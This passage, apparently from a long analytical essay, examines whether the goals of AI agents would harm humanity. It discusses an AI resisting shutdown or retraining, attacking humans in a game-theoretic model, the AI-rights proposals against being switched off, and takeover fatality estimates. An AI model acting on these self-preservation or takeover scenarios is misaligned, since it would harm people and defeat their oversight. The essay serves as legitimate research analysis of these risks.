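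A strong correlation can also go with a small effect. In one comparison between short-sighted agents that could overlap, the human stayed in the same cell while the AI's position changed. The human's POWER was 0.680 when the AI was in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI was at a junction, where it had more choices, a loss of about 4 per cent, which is not catastrophic.

Other features of the set-up favour the AI. The human can't learn from what the AI does, bargain with it or switch it off. The AI also knows exactly how the human will behave and risks nothing by getting in the way. The experiments show that agents with unrelated goals can come into conflict without hostility, and that their ability to obstruct each other can ease or worsen the conflict. To infer serious harm to people, we would need to know that a real AI could restrict them this easily, and that they would lose something they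 couldn't live without.

### Machines need different physical conditions

The systems theorist Forrest Landry and the writer Remmelt Ellen argue that machines could make Earth uninhabitable even if none of them aimed to. They call this substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the physical material an AI runs on. An introduction to the theory, *Substrate Needs Convergence*, limits it to completely self-sufficient, long-lasting machine systems. The theory therefore doesn't apply to an AI that needs people to build its chips.

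In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen argues that natural selection acts on the components of a self-sufficient system in the same way whatever the system's goal is. Hardware wears out, so the system has to make its own spare parts, which means running mines, chemical plants and chip factories. Its software and equipment also keep changing. If a new component happens to affect its surroundings in a way that leads to more components like it, that kind of component will become more common, whether or not the system intended the effect.

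The system could try to find and correct effects that harm people, but Ellen argues that it can't detect them all. Removing the components whose harmful effects it detects leaves more room for those whose harmful effects it misses. Over time, the environment would come to suit the machines.

Conditions that suit machines can kill people. Making silicon chips takes temperatures above 1,400 °C, and chips run best when extremely cold, while people always need something close to room temperature. Ellen accepts that a system could measure and control temperature. The argument is stronger for the many subtler conditions that people depend on and that nobody may think to measure. Landry estimates that the process would cause extinctions across the whole ecosystem in under 500 years. Ellen gives several reasons to expect it to be fast, such as the speed at which factories can produce new components,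 but doesn't calculate how fast.

The main objection is that intelligent planning works much faster than natural selection. A critic who replied to Ellen's post imagines an AI with many copies that constantly compare their software and switch off any copy that has changed, so that hardly any errors survive. The critic adds that an AI that cared about people could build its factories on uninhabited planets. Ellen replies that individual bits are easy to correct, but that something like the combined effects of many automated factories is much harder to correct. Ellen also thinks the critic can't assume the AI would keep caring about people, because selection would change that too.

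Ellen is right that checking the software wouldn't stop a factory from leaking something poisonous. But Ellen also claims that no such system could ever be safe. For that to be true, undetected side effects would have to build up to deadly levels before the system noticed people falling ill and changed course, even though it might have centuries to do so. Ellen's post gives reasons to worry about this but doesn't show that it is unavoidable.

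An AI indifferent to people might create deadly conditions even without natural selection. Suppose its machines last longer in air with little oxygen. It could remove the oxygen from a sealed building or from the whole atmosphere, but the building would take far less effort. The AI would choose the atmosphere only if it had machines in so many places that sealing them in took more effort than changing the planet, and if people couldn't stop it.

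The critic also suggests that an AI that couldn't exist without killing people could notice this and shut itself down, perhaps after warning people not to build another. Ellen considers it reckless to stake all life on Earth on that. If an AI did have a goal that was best pursued partly by switching itself off in this situation, the goal would be human-compatible but not self-preserving. If Landry and Ellen are right, then for a self-sufficient machine system that stays on Earth, every goal that favours running for centuries is harmful.

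## How much concern for humans must a goal contain to leave them unharmed?

An agent that is completely indifferent to people has no reason to avoid harming them when it would gain from doing so. Some think a goal is safe only if it contains nearly everything people care about, because a powerful agent will sacrifice whatever the goal leaves out. Others think a tiny amount of concern would be enough, because a powerful agent could spare people while giving up almost nothing.

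### Goals with something missing

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that human values have many parts and that losing one of them can ruin the future. He imagines that a mind with almost all our values, but without our dislike of repetition, might replay one excellent experience until the end of time. Another mind might value the feeling of discovery but not discovery itself, and so have that feeling forever without learning anything. He claims that more than one such omission would be this bad, but not that every one would. His conclusion is about how much the future would be worth, not whether people would survive.

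In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a more general result about incomplete goals. In their model, people want more of each of the world's several attributes, but limited resources make it impossible to keep increasing all of them. People give a robot a goal that mentions only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to score better on that goal.

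Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The total benefit is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 to each, for a total of 20. If the robot maximises only revenue plus engagement quality, and no attribute can fall below zero, it ends up with about 7.1 of each and nothing of the other two, for a total of about 14.

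Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the goal leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute its goal includes.

Under their main theorem, the robot eventually brings human utility down to any given level, however low, or below it, as long as one of the omitted attributes can fall far enough. This is guaranteed for every incomplete goal of the kind they consider if and only if the model meets a condition called compactness. Loosely, compactness means that changing the world too much in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. In a typical case, the more there already is of an attribute, the less value adding to it brings for the resources used.

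The conditions seem reasonable for some things people need to survive, such as oxygen. An atmosphere with no oxygen is physically possible and would kill nearly everyone. The damage from losing diversity on a website is more limited, because diversity can't fall below zero.

The theorem applies to attributes that a goal leaves out, which means giving them a weight of zero. Suppose the designers give diversity and well-being a tenth of the weight of the other two attributes. The robot then keeps about 0.7 of each, and gives up only about half a per cent of its revenue and engagement quality to do so. It still neglects them, but a small weight is enough to stop it driving them to zero.

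A small weight on the wrong thing can also do a lot of damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that must pass through a useful intermediate state to reach its intended goal. Its designers mistakenly give the intermediate state one twentieth of the goal's reward. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that reaching the goal earns a reward of 100 but the agent must then wait 1,000 steps for another chance, an average of about 0.1 per step. Staying in the intermediate state gives 5 per step, so the agent stays there and never reaches the goal. Self-preservation is an obvious candidate for this kind of mistake because it is useful for so many goals.

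### How close is close enough

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that removing a whole component of human values is not a small error. Human faces are fragile in the same way, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face, but image generators trained on photographs almost never omit the nose. Grace thinks that leaving out boredom is a mistake a person would make when writing down human values from memory, while a system that learned from many examples would be more likely to get everything slightly wrong.

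People's values also differ from one another, and might still differ after long reflection. If an AI's values differed from yours no more than another person's do, the future it chose might be no worse for you than one chosen by other people. Grace therefore thinks that predicting disaster requires showing that an AI's goals are too far from ours, not just that they are imperfect, and nobody knows how far is too far. She adds that she can't describe a utility function that is very close to a human one and also catastrophic. Valuing satisfaction a little more than joy, for example, doesn't sound catastrophic.

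The image generator in her analogy usually produces typical faces, but a strong optimiser looks for whatever scores highest by its own standard, and this may be unlike any example it learned from. A commenter on a post by Soares similarly says that something an AI values may go together with keeping humans alive and well while the AI is fairly weak, but no longer do so when the AI is very intelligent. The analogy is therefore good evidence that a learned goal wouldn't omit something as obvious as a nose, but weaker evidence about what would happen if an agent pursued that goal to extremes.

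### What it would cost to spare people

In that post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues, as he did with Benson-Tilsen, that the resources of space wouldn't make an indifferent superintelligence leave Earth alone. For example, surrounding the Sun with solar collectors would freeze Earth even if the AI never touched the planet. He also thinks people who had just built one superintelligence might build a rival, and that killing them would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent it.

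The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that Soares should estimate how much an AI would gain by not sparing humans. He guesses between a trillionth and a billionth of its eventual resources. Most of that gain would come from avoiding delay, because an AI that kept Earth habitable while it built up its industry might expand about a month more slowly. He thinks a powerful AI could also protect itself from people using less than a trillionth of its resources. A commenter who agreed with him added that even several AI guards for each person would use little energy compared with what human bodies need.

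If leaving humans unharmed takes so few resources, even a very slight preference about people outweighs keeping those resources. Christiano calculates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People would pay far more than that for many things that do them no good, such as treating fictional characters well.

Yudkowsky argues that the size of the solar system doesn't make Earth safe from an AI. Earth receives only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, so an AI that enclosed the Sun could let our sunlight through and lose very little energy. He compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, who then had about $170 billion, for $77. That is the same fraction of Arnault's wealth, and Yudkowsky says he would refuse. A commenter pointed out that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, but that doesn't mean he would give $77 to any particular stranger.

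The analogy shows that wealth alone doesn't give anyone a motive to be generous. It doesn't apply to Christiano's argument, which is about agents that have some such motive. Yudkowsky uses it against the narrower argument from the size of the solar system. In the *Transcript* of a question-and-answer session with the podcast *Bankless*, Yudkowsky agrees that an AI would need to care about us only "by a very tiny fraction" to spare us. So he and Christiano agree that a little of the right kind of concern would be enough, but disagree about how likely an AI is to have it.

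### Counting the goals that leave people something

A simple example shows how the cost of sparing people affects the share of harmful goals. Suppose an agent's goal gives each outcome the score

aR + bW

where R is the amount of resources the agent takes and W is human welfare. The agent wants resources, so a is positive, but b can be positive, negative or zero. Think of a and b as the coordinates of an arrow, with a measured to the right and b upwards. The arrow can point anywhere from straight down to straight up, a range of 180 degrees, and we treat every direction in that range as equally likely. Suppose also that the agent has to stay in operation to carry out any of its plans, so all these goals are self-preserving.

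In the simplest trade-off, R + W = 1 and neither can be negative. Each unit of resources the agent takes lowers people's welfare by one unit, so the agent takes everything whenever a is greater than b. That covers 135 of the 180 degrees, or 75 per cent of goals. With the other 25 per cent, the agent takes nothing, except in the rare case where a and b are equal. Under this trade-off, an agent that cares about welfare half as much as it cares about resources leaves people no more than an agent that doesn't care about them at all.

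Now suppose that R² + W² = 1, which is a quarter of a circle. A small gain in welfare now takes very few resources, since raising W from 0 to 0.1 reduces R by only half a per cent. Every agent with a positive b therefore leaves people something, and the share of agents that take everything falls to 50 per cent. But what they leave may be too little. An agent that gives welfare a hundredth of the weight it gives resources leaves people a W of only about 0.01. If people need a W of at least 0.5 to avoid serious harm, about 67 per cent of goals are still harmful.

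Christiano's estimate suggests a third trade-off, in which the agent can leave people completely unharmed by giving up a billionth of its resources. It then spares them whenever b is more than a billionth of a.

| Trade-off | Goals that take everything | Goals that leave people something |
|---|---|---|
| R + W = 1 | 75% | 25% |
| R² + W² = 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Sparing people costs a billionth of R | Just over 50% | Just under 50% |

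The first figure can't fall below 50 per cent, however few resources it takes to spare people, because b is negative for half of the goals, which makes them hostile. Our measure makes hostile goals very common and gives complete indifference, where b is exactly zero, a share of zero. Soares and Yudkowsky would probably object to this, since they think indifference is the main danger. If 80 per cent of goals are instead completely indifferent and we draw the rest as before, about 90 per cent of goals take everything even when sparing people takes only a billionth of the resources. If every goal has a positive b and we draw its direction uniformly, almost none do. The result therefore depends on both the measure and the shape of the trade-off.

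A concern for humans that is slight compared with an agent's other values may still have to outweigh an enormous amount of resources to protect us. Suppose an agent could reach a billion galaxies, and sparing Earth would delay it enough to lose one of them. It would spare us only if it valued human survival more than that one galaxy. If it values each galaxy at 1, valuing our survival at 0.5 is too little, while 2 is enough, even though 2 is a tiny fraction of the billion it assigns to all the galaxies.

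Competition between AIs could greatly increase how much an AI must give up to spare people. Christiano thinks this is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Developing a few days faster hardly changes the total resources available, but it could let one AI win a war against its competitors. Even if sparing people would require almost no sacrifice in peacetime, the trade-off that AI faces during the war may be closer to R + W = 1.

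### What the concern has to be about

*On the fragility of values* considers an agent that maximises W + U, where W is human welfare and U is some other goal. If raising W by one unit lowers U very little, the resulting world will be good. On this view, human values are fairly robust once someone has fully defined them, and the fragile part is the definition. The example treats W as an accurate measure of welfare, but an agent might care about something that only resembles welfare.

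Yudkowsky and Soares similarly deny that a little concern is easier to instil than a lot. Yudkowsky argues by analogy that if a computer runs an old operating system most of the time and Windows 11 only briefly, somebody still has to write all of Windows 11. Soares says that making an AI care about people a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning it, at least for a very capable AI that has reflected on its values.

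Christiano disputes this in a discussion of another post by Soares, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He thinks that humans care a little about what weaker creatures themselves want, and that an AI might do the same for us. Soares answers that if he could spend $5 on fish, he would rather eventually lead them to learn the meaning of friendship than simply satisfy their preferences. An AI with that sort of kindness might change us in ways we would hate. Christiano replies that people normally try something else when the person they are trying to help strongly dislikes the help. An AI doesn't need a complete theory of human values to notice that we object to being killed.

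This is a strong reply if the AI cares about the preferences of people who already exist. One commenter gives a reason to doubt that it would. He hates factory farming and would spend much of his money to end it, but he wouldn't mind a future without chickens. Oliver Habryka thinks a powerful AI that examined its own values would probably stop favoring minds that already exist, and might prefer to create others it liked better. He suspects that ideas such as "existing", "weak" and "preference" would turn out to be confused.

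Christiano doesn't believe that humans would give up 99 per cent of their kindness to existing creatures if they thought about it for long enough. Another participant argues that an agent with some kindness would also care how its values developed, and so would avoid changes that would predictably destroy that kindness. Habryka answers that such a change needn't horrify the agent going through it, even if it would horrify us.

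Yudkowsky's operating-system analogy goes too far if concern for humans is mainly a wish not to do things to people that they would object to. This wish is easier to define than everything that makes life worthwhile, and the AI can ask people when it is unsure. But the analogy is a reasonable warning about an AI that values something merely human-like, because such an AI might replace people with something that satisfies that value better.

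Small dislikes are also more dangerous when acting on them takes few resources. A participant in the discussion asks why an AI with a slight concern for the weak couldn't also slightly enjoy having power over others or watching its enemies suffer. Christiano accepts that it could. He claims that an AI is likely to have some preference about people, but not that the preference would be friendly.

### Greenblatt's estimates

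In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt considers a case where misaligned AIs, meaning ones that flagrantly go against their developers' intentions, have seized effectively all power. He guesses that about half of the people alive would die on average, and that the chance of human extinction is about 25 per cent.

Like Christiano, he thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of their long-run resources. He gives an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to do it, either because they cared about people or because other powerful beings, such as aliens, would reward them for it. He also gives a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, which leaves about a 70 per cent chance that the AIs would have a motive and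 that it would be enough to keep people alive.

Greenblatt describes several ways in which a slight motive to keep people alive could fail to save them. The AIs might be so impatient that even a month's delay mattered to them, or they might be racing each other and unable to agree to slow down. They might also give the task such low priority that they never got round to it, as often happens with easy but unimportant tasks in human organisations.

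After adjusting for the chance that the AIs care much more than slightly, or don't want to expand quickly, he estimates that industrial expansion has a 25 per cent chance of killing a large fraction of people and a 15 per cent chance of killing everyone. He adds an 8 per cent chance of many deaths and a 4 per cent chance of extinction from AIs that actively want to kill people. If expansion doesn't wipe people out, he expects the takeover itself to kill about 25 per cent of them on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction. An AI that cares only slightly about people would probably do little to prevent deaths in the takeover, because killing them might improve its chances of winning.

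These estimates are very uncertain, as Greenblatt says. In the discussion of Soares's post, he had earlier put the chance that AIs would kill more than 99 per cent of people after a takeover at 50 per cent, and he later lowered it to about 20 per cent. A reader of the 2025 notes put the chance that the AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. If we replace Greenblatt's 85 per cent with 15 per cent and leave his 20 per cent unchanged, the chance that a slight motive protects people falls from about 70 per cent to 12 per cent.

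The estimates also don't measure what fraction of all goals is harmful. Greenblatt considers only AIs that people might build and that have already taken control from them. If losing control counts as serious harm, every case he considers is harmful, and his percentages are estimates of how many of those cases are also deadly.

### Rules against harm

If a goal gives human welfare only a finite weight, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. A goal can instead include a rule that forbids certain actions, however much the agent would gain from them. In the example where R + W = 1, the rule could be that W must never fall below 0.5. The 75 per cent of agents that would have taken everything would then take half. The rule works equally well for agents that are slightly kind, indifferent or hostile, as long as it is part of their goal and they can't get round it.

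Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a rule of this kind, under which a robot must keep every attribute that its goal doesn't mention at its present level. If the goal also values the mentioned attributes as people would when the others are held fixed, then any change that improves things by the robot's standard also improves them for people. But they admit that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. The rule is therefore hard to define, like the weight.

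They also consider letting people change the robot's goal at regular intervals, so that it always promotes whatever they care about most at the time. This can guarantee steady improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world too quickly for people to react. The robot also has to let people keep changing its goal, but according to Clark's argument about human override, many agents have a reason to prevent that.

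Some evidence suggests that designers would want agents to follow rules. Grace remarks that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who try to help the company in unforeseen ways. A commenter on Soares's post thinks that AIs trained on human culture might come to respect the boundaries of other beings without caring about humans in particular. Such an AI would have no reason to create humans if there weren't any, but it would leave existing ones alone, as it would a species of intelligent octopus. This respect would also rule out replacing people with minds the AI preferred.

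A rule against harm must also cover risk. Almost everything an agent does has a tiny chance of injuring someone, so a rule that forbids all risk would leave it unable to act. A rule that allows each risk below some limit could still let many small risks add up to a large one.

### Surviving and having a good future

An AI could spare people's lives and still leave them very little. The reader who doubted Greenblatt's estimate gives the example of an AI that loses 1 unit of utility for each person it kills, gains 1,000 from each star it uses for its own purposes, and gains 10 from each star it gives to people. Killing 8 billion people would lower its utility as much as losing 8 million stars, so it would accept a short delay to keep them alive. But it would never give them a star, because it gains a hundred times as much by keeping the star for itself.

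Greenblatt describes a harsher version, in which an AI with a tiny amount of concern for humans boils the oceans but keeps people alive in a shelter. Preserving Earth would take more of the AI's resources than preserving people, though he thinks it would probably still take less than a billionth of them. Soares gives the example of horses, whose population fell dramatically after the invention of the car. Many of the remaining horses are alive because people like having them around.

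Someone could therefore accept both that a little concern would probably keep humanity alive and Yudkowsky's claim that a goal has to include much more of what we value for the future to be good. Whether the goal of the reader's AI counts as harmful depends on the standard of harm, because people survive under it but lose control of almost everything beyond their own lives.

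## Can a goal that ignores humans still leave them alone?

An agent whose goal includes no concern for people can still do best by leaving them alone. The goal may be so modest that harming people would not help achieve it, or harming them may be a bad way to achieve it. How long either reason holds depends on how powerful the agent becomes.

### Limits on amount

An agent that wants 32 paperclips could still have a use for things people own after making them, because it can always use more resources to check its work. Bostrom concludes that it might therefore acquire resources without limit if doing so had no relevant downside for it.

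That condition matters because each round of checking gains less than the one before. Let success be worth 1 and failure 0. If the agent is 99.9 per cent sure of success, becoming 99.99 per cent sure is worth

0.9999 − 0.999 = 0.0009

so the agent won't take this step if it costs more than 0.0009. Reaching 99.999 per cent is worth only another 0.00009, and complete certainty would add just 0.001 in total. If every further project costs the agent at least 0.002, it stops at 99.9 per cent.

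Using up a resource deters an agent only if it lowers the agent's score by its own goal. Using electricity doesn't lower the score of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips, and once it has made them, it has no other use for electricity. Bostrom's condition is therefore easier to meet than it seems.

Designers could add an energy penalty to the goal, for example by subtracting 0.001 for every kilowatt-hour the agent uses. The agent would then never use more than one kilowatt-hour to become more certain that it had met its goal. That should rule out a large construction project, but a very capable agent might still do serious damage with so little energy, perhaps by releasing a computer virus.

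Risk can also deter the agent from fighting people. If fighting carried a 1 per cent chance of losing the paperclips, that risk would lower the agent's expected value by about 0.01, roughly ten times the most it could gain. The agent would have no reason to fight, though it might still buy more measuring equipment.

The calculation changes if people are likely to interfere. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will recycle the paperclips. Preventing this could raise the agent's chance of success by up to 20 percentage points, so a 1 per cent risk no longer deters the agent. A limited goal is therefore safest when the agent can almost certainly achieve it without getting in anyone's way.

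### Diminishing returns

Some agents always want more of something but value each additional unit less than the last. If n paperclips are worth n/(n + 1) to such an agent, then 99 are worth 0.99 and 999 are worth 0.999. Suppose it has 99 paperclips and could try to seize enough material from people to make another 900, but would end up with none if it failed. It should try only if its chance of success is above 0.99/0.999, or about 99.1 per cent. An agent that values every paperclip equally should try if its chance is above 99/999, or about 9.9 per cent.

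Diminishing returns therefore make an agent far more cautious about a fight it might lose. It still has a reason to take the material, because it would gain 0.009 if it could do so without risk or effort. Bostrom expects resources to keep getting easier to acquire as technology improves, so he thinks even steeply diminishing returns might not stop a superintelligence from expanding.

### Limits on place and time

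Bostrom also considers a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. This goal doesn't restrict where the agent gets its resources, so it could still use those in the rest of the universe to build defences for the planet, or computers to work out how best to use the planet.

The same is true if the agent cares only about a place far from people. An agent on the Moon might want to grow the largest possible crystal in one crater. If fetching a unit of material from Earth uses up 1.5 units, the agent does better to leave Earth alone. If better rockets reduce this to 0.5 units, the agent gains half a unit for every unit it fetches, and distance no longer protects people.

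Even if an AI left Earth for good, people might build another that stayed. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, imagine very intelligent systems that leave immediately without harming anyone, and expect AI companies to then go back to work on systems they could use. This doesn't make the departing systems' goals harmful, but it means one harmless AI wouldn't keep people safe for long.

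A time limit rules out harm that takes too long to be useful, so it protects people less the faster an agent can act. An agent that wants to finish a calculation within an hour gains nothing by covering farmland with solar panels, but it might gain by taking over a hospital's computers, which could take only minutes.

An agent's impatience protects humans less than a deadline would. Suppose an agent values each year half as much as the year before, so resources it gains in the distant future are worth almost nothing to it today. Bostrom points out that the resources it would spend then to get them are discounted in the same way. If launching a space probe uses 1 unit of resources and brings in 5 units a year later, the return is worth 2.5 units at launch, which is more than the 1 unit spent. Ten years before the launch, both amounts are worth 1/1,024 as much to the agent, so it should still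 plan to launch the probe.

### Conflict and the risk of defeat

Attacking people can be a bad strategy for an AI that depends on them or might lose to them, as Clark's comparison of responses to human override showed. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) focus on moderately powerful AI systems, which have some chance of escaping human control but would risk a great deal in an all-out conflict. They expect such systems to be the most common kind in the short and medium term.

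Their model has two players, humans and AIs. Each can either attack the other, which means trying to disempower it permanently, or ignore it and pursue its own goals. For humans, attacking includes shutting down or retraining the AI. The table gives the AI's payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

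If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If they don't, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI therefore does better by attacking, whatever humans do, and humans face the same choice. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Salib and Goldstein explain that only the order of the numbers matters, not their exact values. That order depends on assumptions, including that a successful attacker gains valuable resources and that attacking is better than having to defend. They acknowledge that other games could describe the situation, but chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

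The payoffs also depend on what the AI wants. An agent that is 99.9 per cent sure of its 32 paperclips already gets almost everything it could want from peace, so the table's payoffs, which make victory worth two thirds more than peace, don't fit it. It would have almost no reason to attack if it expected people to leave it alone, though it might attack if it expected them to melt down its paperclips. The model therefore applies better to agents with open-ended goals, or to agents that people are trying to replace.

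### Making peace more valuable

Giving AIs a legal right not to be shut down or deleted prevents this conflict in one version of Salib and Goldstein's model. People still make the AI serve their purposes, but treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from fighting, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone.

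The arrangement is fragile. If an attack on a side that doesn't fight back were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there wouldn't be enough for both sides, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and people need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement. The AI might also doubt that people would keep a promise that made them worse off.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. A contract not to fight would be worthless, because nobody would be left to enforce it after one side had destroyed the other. But courts could enforce ordinary bargains, such as a cure for a disease in return for computing power. Both sides would gain from each bargain, and the gains would add up over time.

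To add some invented numbers to their model, suppose trade is worth 200 a year to each side during peace. The AI would gain 2,000 at once by attacking people who had left it alone. If it didn't discount the future and expected to trade for more than ten years, it would do better to keep the peace. But an AI that expected people to attack would still get more by fighting. So in this example, trade makes peace a stable outcome, but not the only one.

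Rights would also make punishment more effective, because an AI that owns property and expects to keep trading has more to lose from a fine than one that expects people to shut it down anyway.

Some experts worry that AI rights would outlaw the off-switch that people might need in an emergency. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that a legal system could balance AIs' rights against human safety, as existing systems balance conflicting human rights. Such a system might preserve the off-switch, but the more often people used it, the less an AI could count on future trade.

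### When an agent no longer needs people

Salib and Goldstein argue that trade could continue even if AIs became better than people at every task, because of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can do 100 units of research or 50 repairs, while a person can do 1 unit of research or 5 repairs. The AI gives up 2 units of research for each repair it does, while a person gives up only 0.2 units. Both therefore gain if the AI trades the person 1 unit of research for each repair.

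Comparative advantage shows that an AI does better to hire people than to do all the work itself, but not that hiring them is better than taking the resources they live on. Suppose the land and energy needed to support a worker for an hour could instead run a machine that does 20 repairs, more than the worker would do. The AI would get more by replacing the worker if it could build the machine and take the resources with little effort. Even if comparative advantage keeps human work valuable, people also need to be able to defend what they own.

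Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument is limited because the most powerful systems might need nothing from people and face no risk in destroying them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point in reply to a critic who compared AIs to countries, which often have conflicting goals without destroying one another. Countries deter each other partly because each can seriously damage the others, but people may not be able to do this to a vastly more powerful AI.

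People could also start a conflict. If they are stronger than the AI now but expect to become weaker, they have a reason to attack while they can still win. Salib and Goldstein think mutually profitable trade would avoid this. That is plausible if both sides expect the profits to last, but less so if people expect the AI to stop needing them, because they would then have little future trade to protect.

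### Ways humanity might survive

Cappelen and colleagues describe four main ways humanity could survive for the next few thousand years:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans research that would make it extremely powerful.
- Extremely powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable any systems that would.

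Humanity needs only one of these to succeed. They estimate the chance of destruction by multiplying the chances that each fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each of the four chances were 50 per cent, the chance of destruction would be about 6 per cent.

AIs' goals could allow humanity to survive even if AIs don't care about people. For example, an AI might be interested only in obscure mathematical questions that it could study without affecting anyone. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that we can rely on this, because they expect AIs to compete with people over scarce resources and to resist human control. The same pressures can make a limited or distant goal harmful. Cappelen and colleagues also count humanity as surviving if it loses only political control, so humanity could survive in their sense and still suffer serious harm.

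Protection that works now also has to last. Cappelen and colleagues argue that small risks accumulate over long periods. If the risk of destruction were 0.1 per cent a year and each year were independent, the total risk over 1,000 years would be about 63 per cent. They also argue that AIs may become more dangerous faster than people learn to control them.

The philosopher Leonard Dung suggested that many superhuman AIs could restrain one another, and Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth way for humanity to survive. In their simple model, many AIs bargain over the world's resources, and those with human values get a share equal to their share of the AI population. If 30 per cent of the AIs had human values, humanity would keep about 30 per cent of the resources. This may be safer than relying on a single AI with a 30 per cent chance of having human values. But the AIs might fight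 instead of bargaining, or those without human values might find it easy to destroy humanity.

Under the model, people get nothing if every AI is indifferent to them, because no AI would bargain for them. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a legal bargain that gives AIs rights, including ownership of the computing resources they need to exist. It argues that a superintelligence would have reason to keep the bargain, partly because the bargain would protect it from other AIs. Indifferent AIs might therefore support a legal system that also protects people, but they could do even better by agreeing on rules that protected only AIs.

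### The same goals at different levels of power

The harmful share of a fixed set of goals changes with an agent's power. Suppose four agents have different goals that ignore people, and each goal is given the same weight. Each agent could attack people and take the resources people need to live, but would lose everything if the attack failed. The two agents with open-ended paperclip goals have 99 paperclips and would have 999 if they won. The agent that wants 32 paperclips is already 99.9 per cent sure of getting them, and winning would make it completely sure.

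| Goal | 5% chance of winning | 95% chance of winning | Certain to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | Harmless | Harmful | Harmful |
| Paperclips with diminishing returns | Harmless | Harmless | Harmful |
| 32 paperclips, with as much certainty as possible | Harmless | Harmless | Harmful |
| Paperclips made only from wire in the workshop, with no effects outside it | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
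| Harmful share | 0% | 25% | 75% |

The goals are the same in every column. The first goal becomes harmful once the chance of winning passes 9.9 per cent, the second at about 99.1 per cent and the third at 99.9 per cent. A different list of goals would give different shares. The first column assumes that a weak agent can't improve its chances by waiting. If it could, its best plan might be to cooperate now and attack later.

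More power can remove a reason to harm people. An agent that gains enough computers of its own to finish its calculation no longer has a reason to take over a hospital's. In the table, the share of harmful goals rises with power because power makes attacking people safer without providing another way to get the same benefits.

The workshop goal is harmless in every column because it limits what the agent may do, as well as what it wants to produce. If the agent gives the lowest possible value to any future in which it has affected anything outside the workshop, taking wire from people outside would make the outcome worse by its own standard, however easy it was to take. A goal that concerns only an immediate act, such as printing a particular digit now, can also stay harmless at every level of power if the agent can already perform the act perfectly without harming anyone. Limits on amount,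 place or time don't guarantee that a goal is harmless, because harming people may still help the agent get a small, local or quick result.

A complete ban on outside effects is as hard to apply as a ban on all risk, because even running the workshop's lights affects a power station somewhere. A looser ban might allow a harmful plan. A strict ban also limits how the agent can protect itself. It could repair its own machinery while it still had wire, but if someone outside decided to cut off the electricity, it couldn't stop them without breaking the ban.

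## How can one set of goals be measured against another?

We can find the harmful share of a list of four paperclip-making agents by counting. Counting doesn't work for the space of all goals, because that space is infinite. Even an agent with only two possible outcomes has infinitely many possible goals, since it can value each outcome to any degree.

### Why counting fails

Mathematicians compare infinite sets by pairing off their members. Two sets have the same cardinality if every member of one can have its own partner in the other, with none left over. The whole numbers have the same cardinality as the even numbers, because we can pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on, even though the even numbers seem half as numerous.

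Two sets of goals can also have the same cardinality when one covers a much larger area than the other. Suppose an agent can either spare people or harm them, and gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1. We can draw its goal as a point in a square, with the utility of sparing people on the horizontal axis and the utility of harming them on the vertical axis. Goals that favour harm fill the triangle above the diagonal. Goals that favour it by more than 0.99 fill a tiny triangle in the top left-hand corner, with one 20,000th of the square's area. If we shrink the large triangle towards that corner to a hundredth of its width and height, we pair every point in one triangle with exactly one point in the other, so the two sets have the same cardinality. For the same reason, we can't infer what share of goals favours an act from Gallow's result that infinitely many goals favour each available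 act.

Calculating what share of goals falls in a given set requires a measure, which is a rule that assigns sizes to sets of goals. The whole goal space must have a size of 1, and the sizes of sets that don't overlap must add up. Area is one such measure for the square, and it gives each of the two large triangles a share of one half. A measure that gave extra weight to the top left-hand corner would also meet both requirements but would produce different shares.

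### Goals as points in a cube

Tarsney extends this picture to any finite number of outcomes. With n outcomes and utilities between 0 and 1, every utility function is a point in an n-dimensional cube. For three outcomes, this is an ordinary cube, which we can cut into six wedges of equal volume, one for each way to rank the outcomes. Each outcome ranks first in two of the six wedges.

Permuting the utilities moves one wedge exactly onto another. A symmetric measure, which treats every permutation alike, must therefore give all six wedges the same size, however it spreads weight inside them. The same reasoning works for longer lists. If k of the n outcomes belong to some set, and the agent breaks ties at random, the chance that its best outcome is in that set is

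k ÷ n

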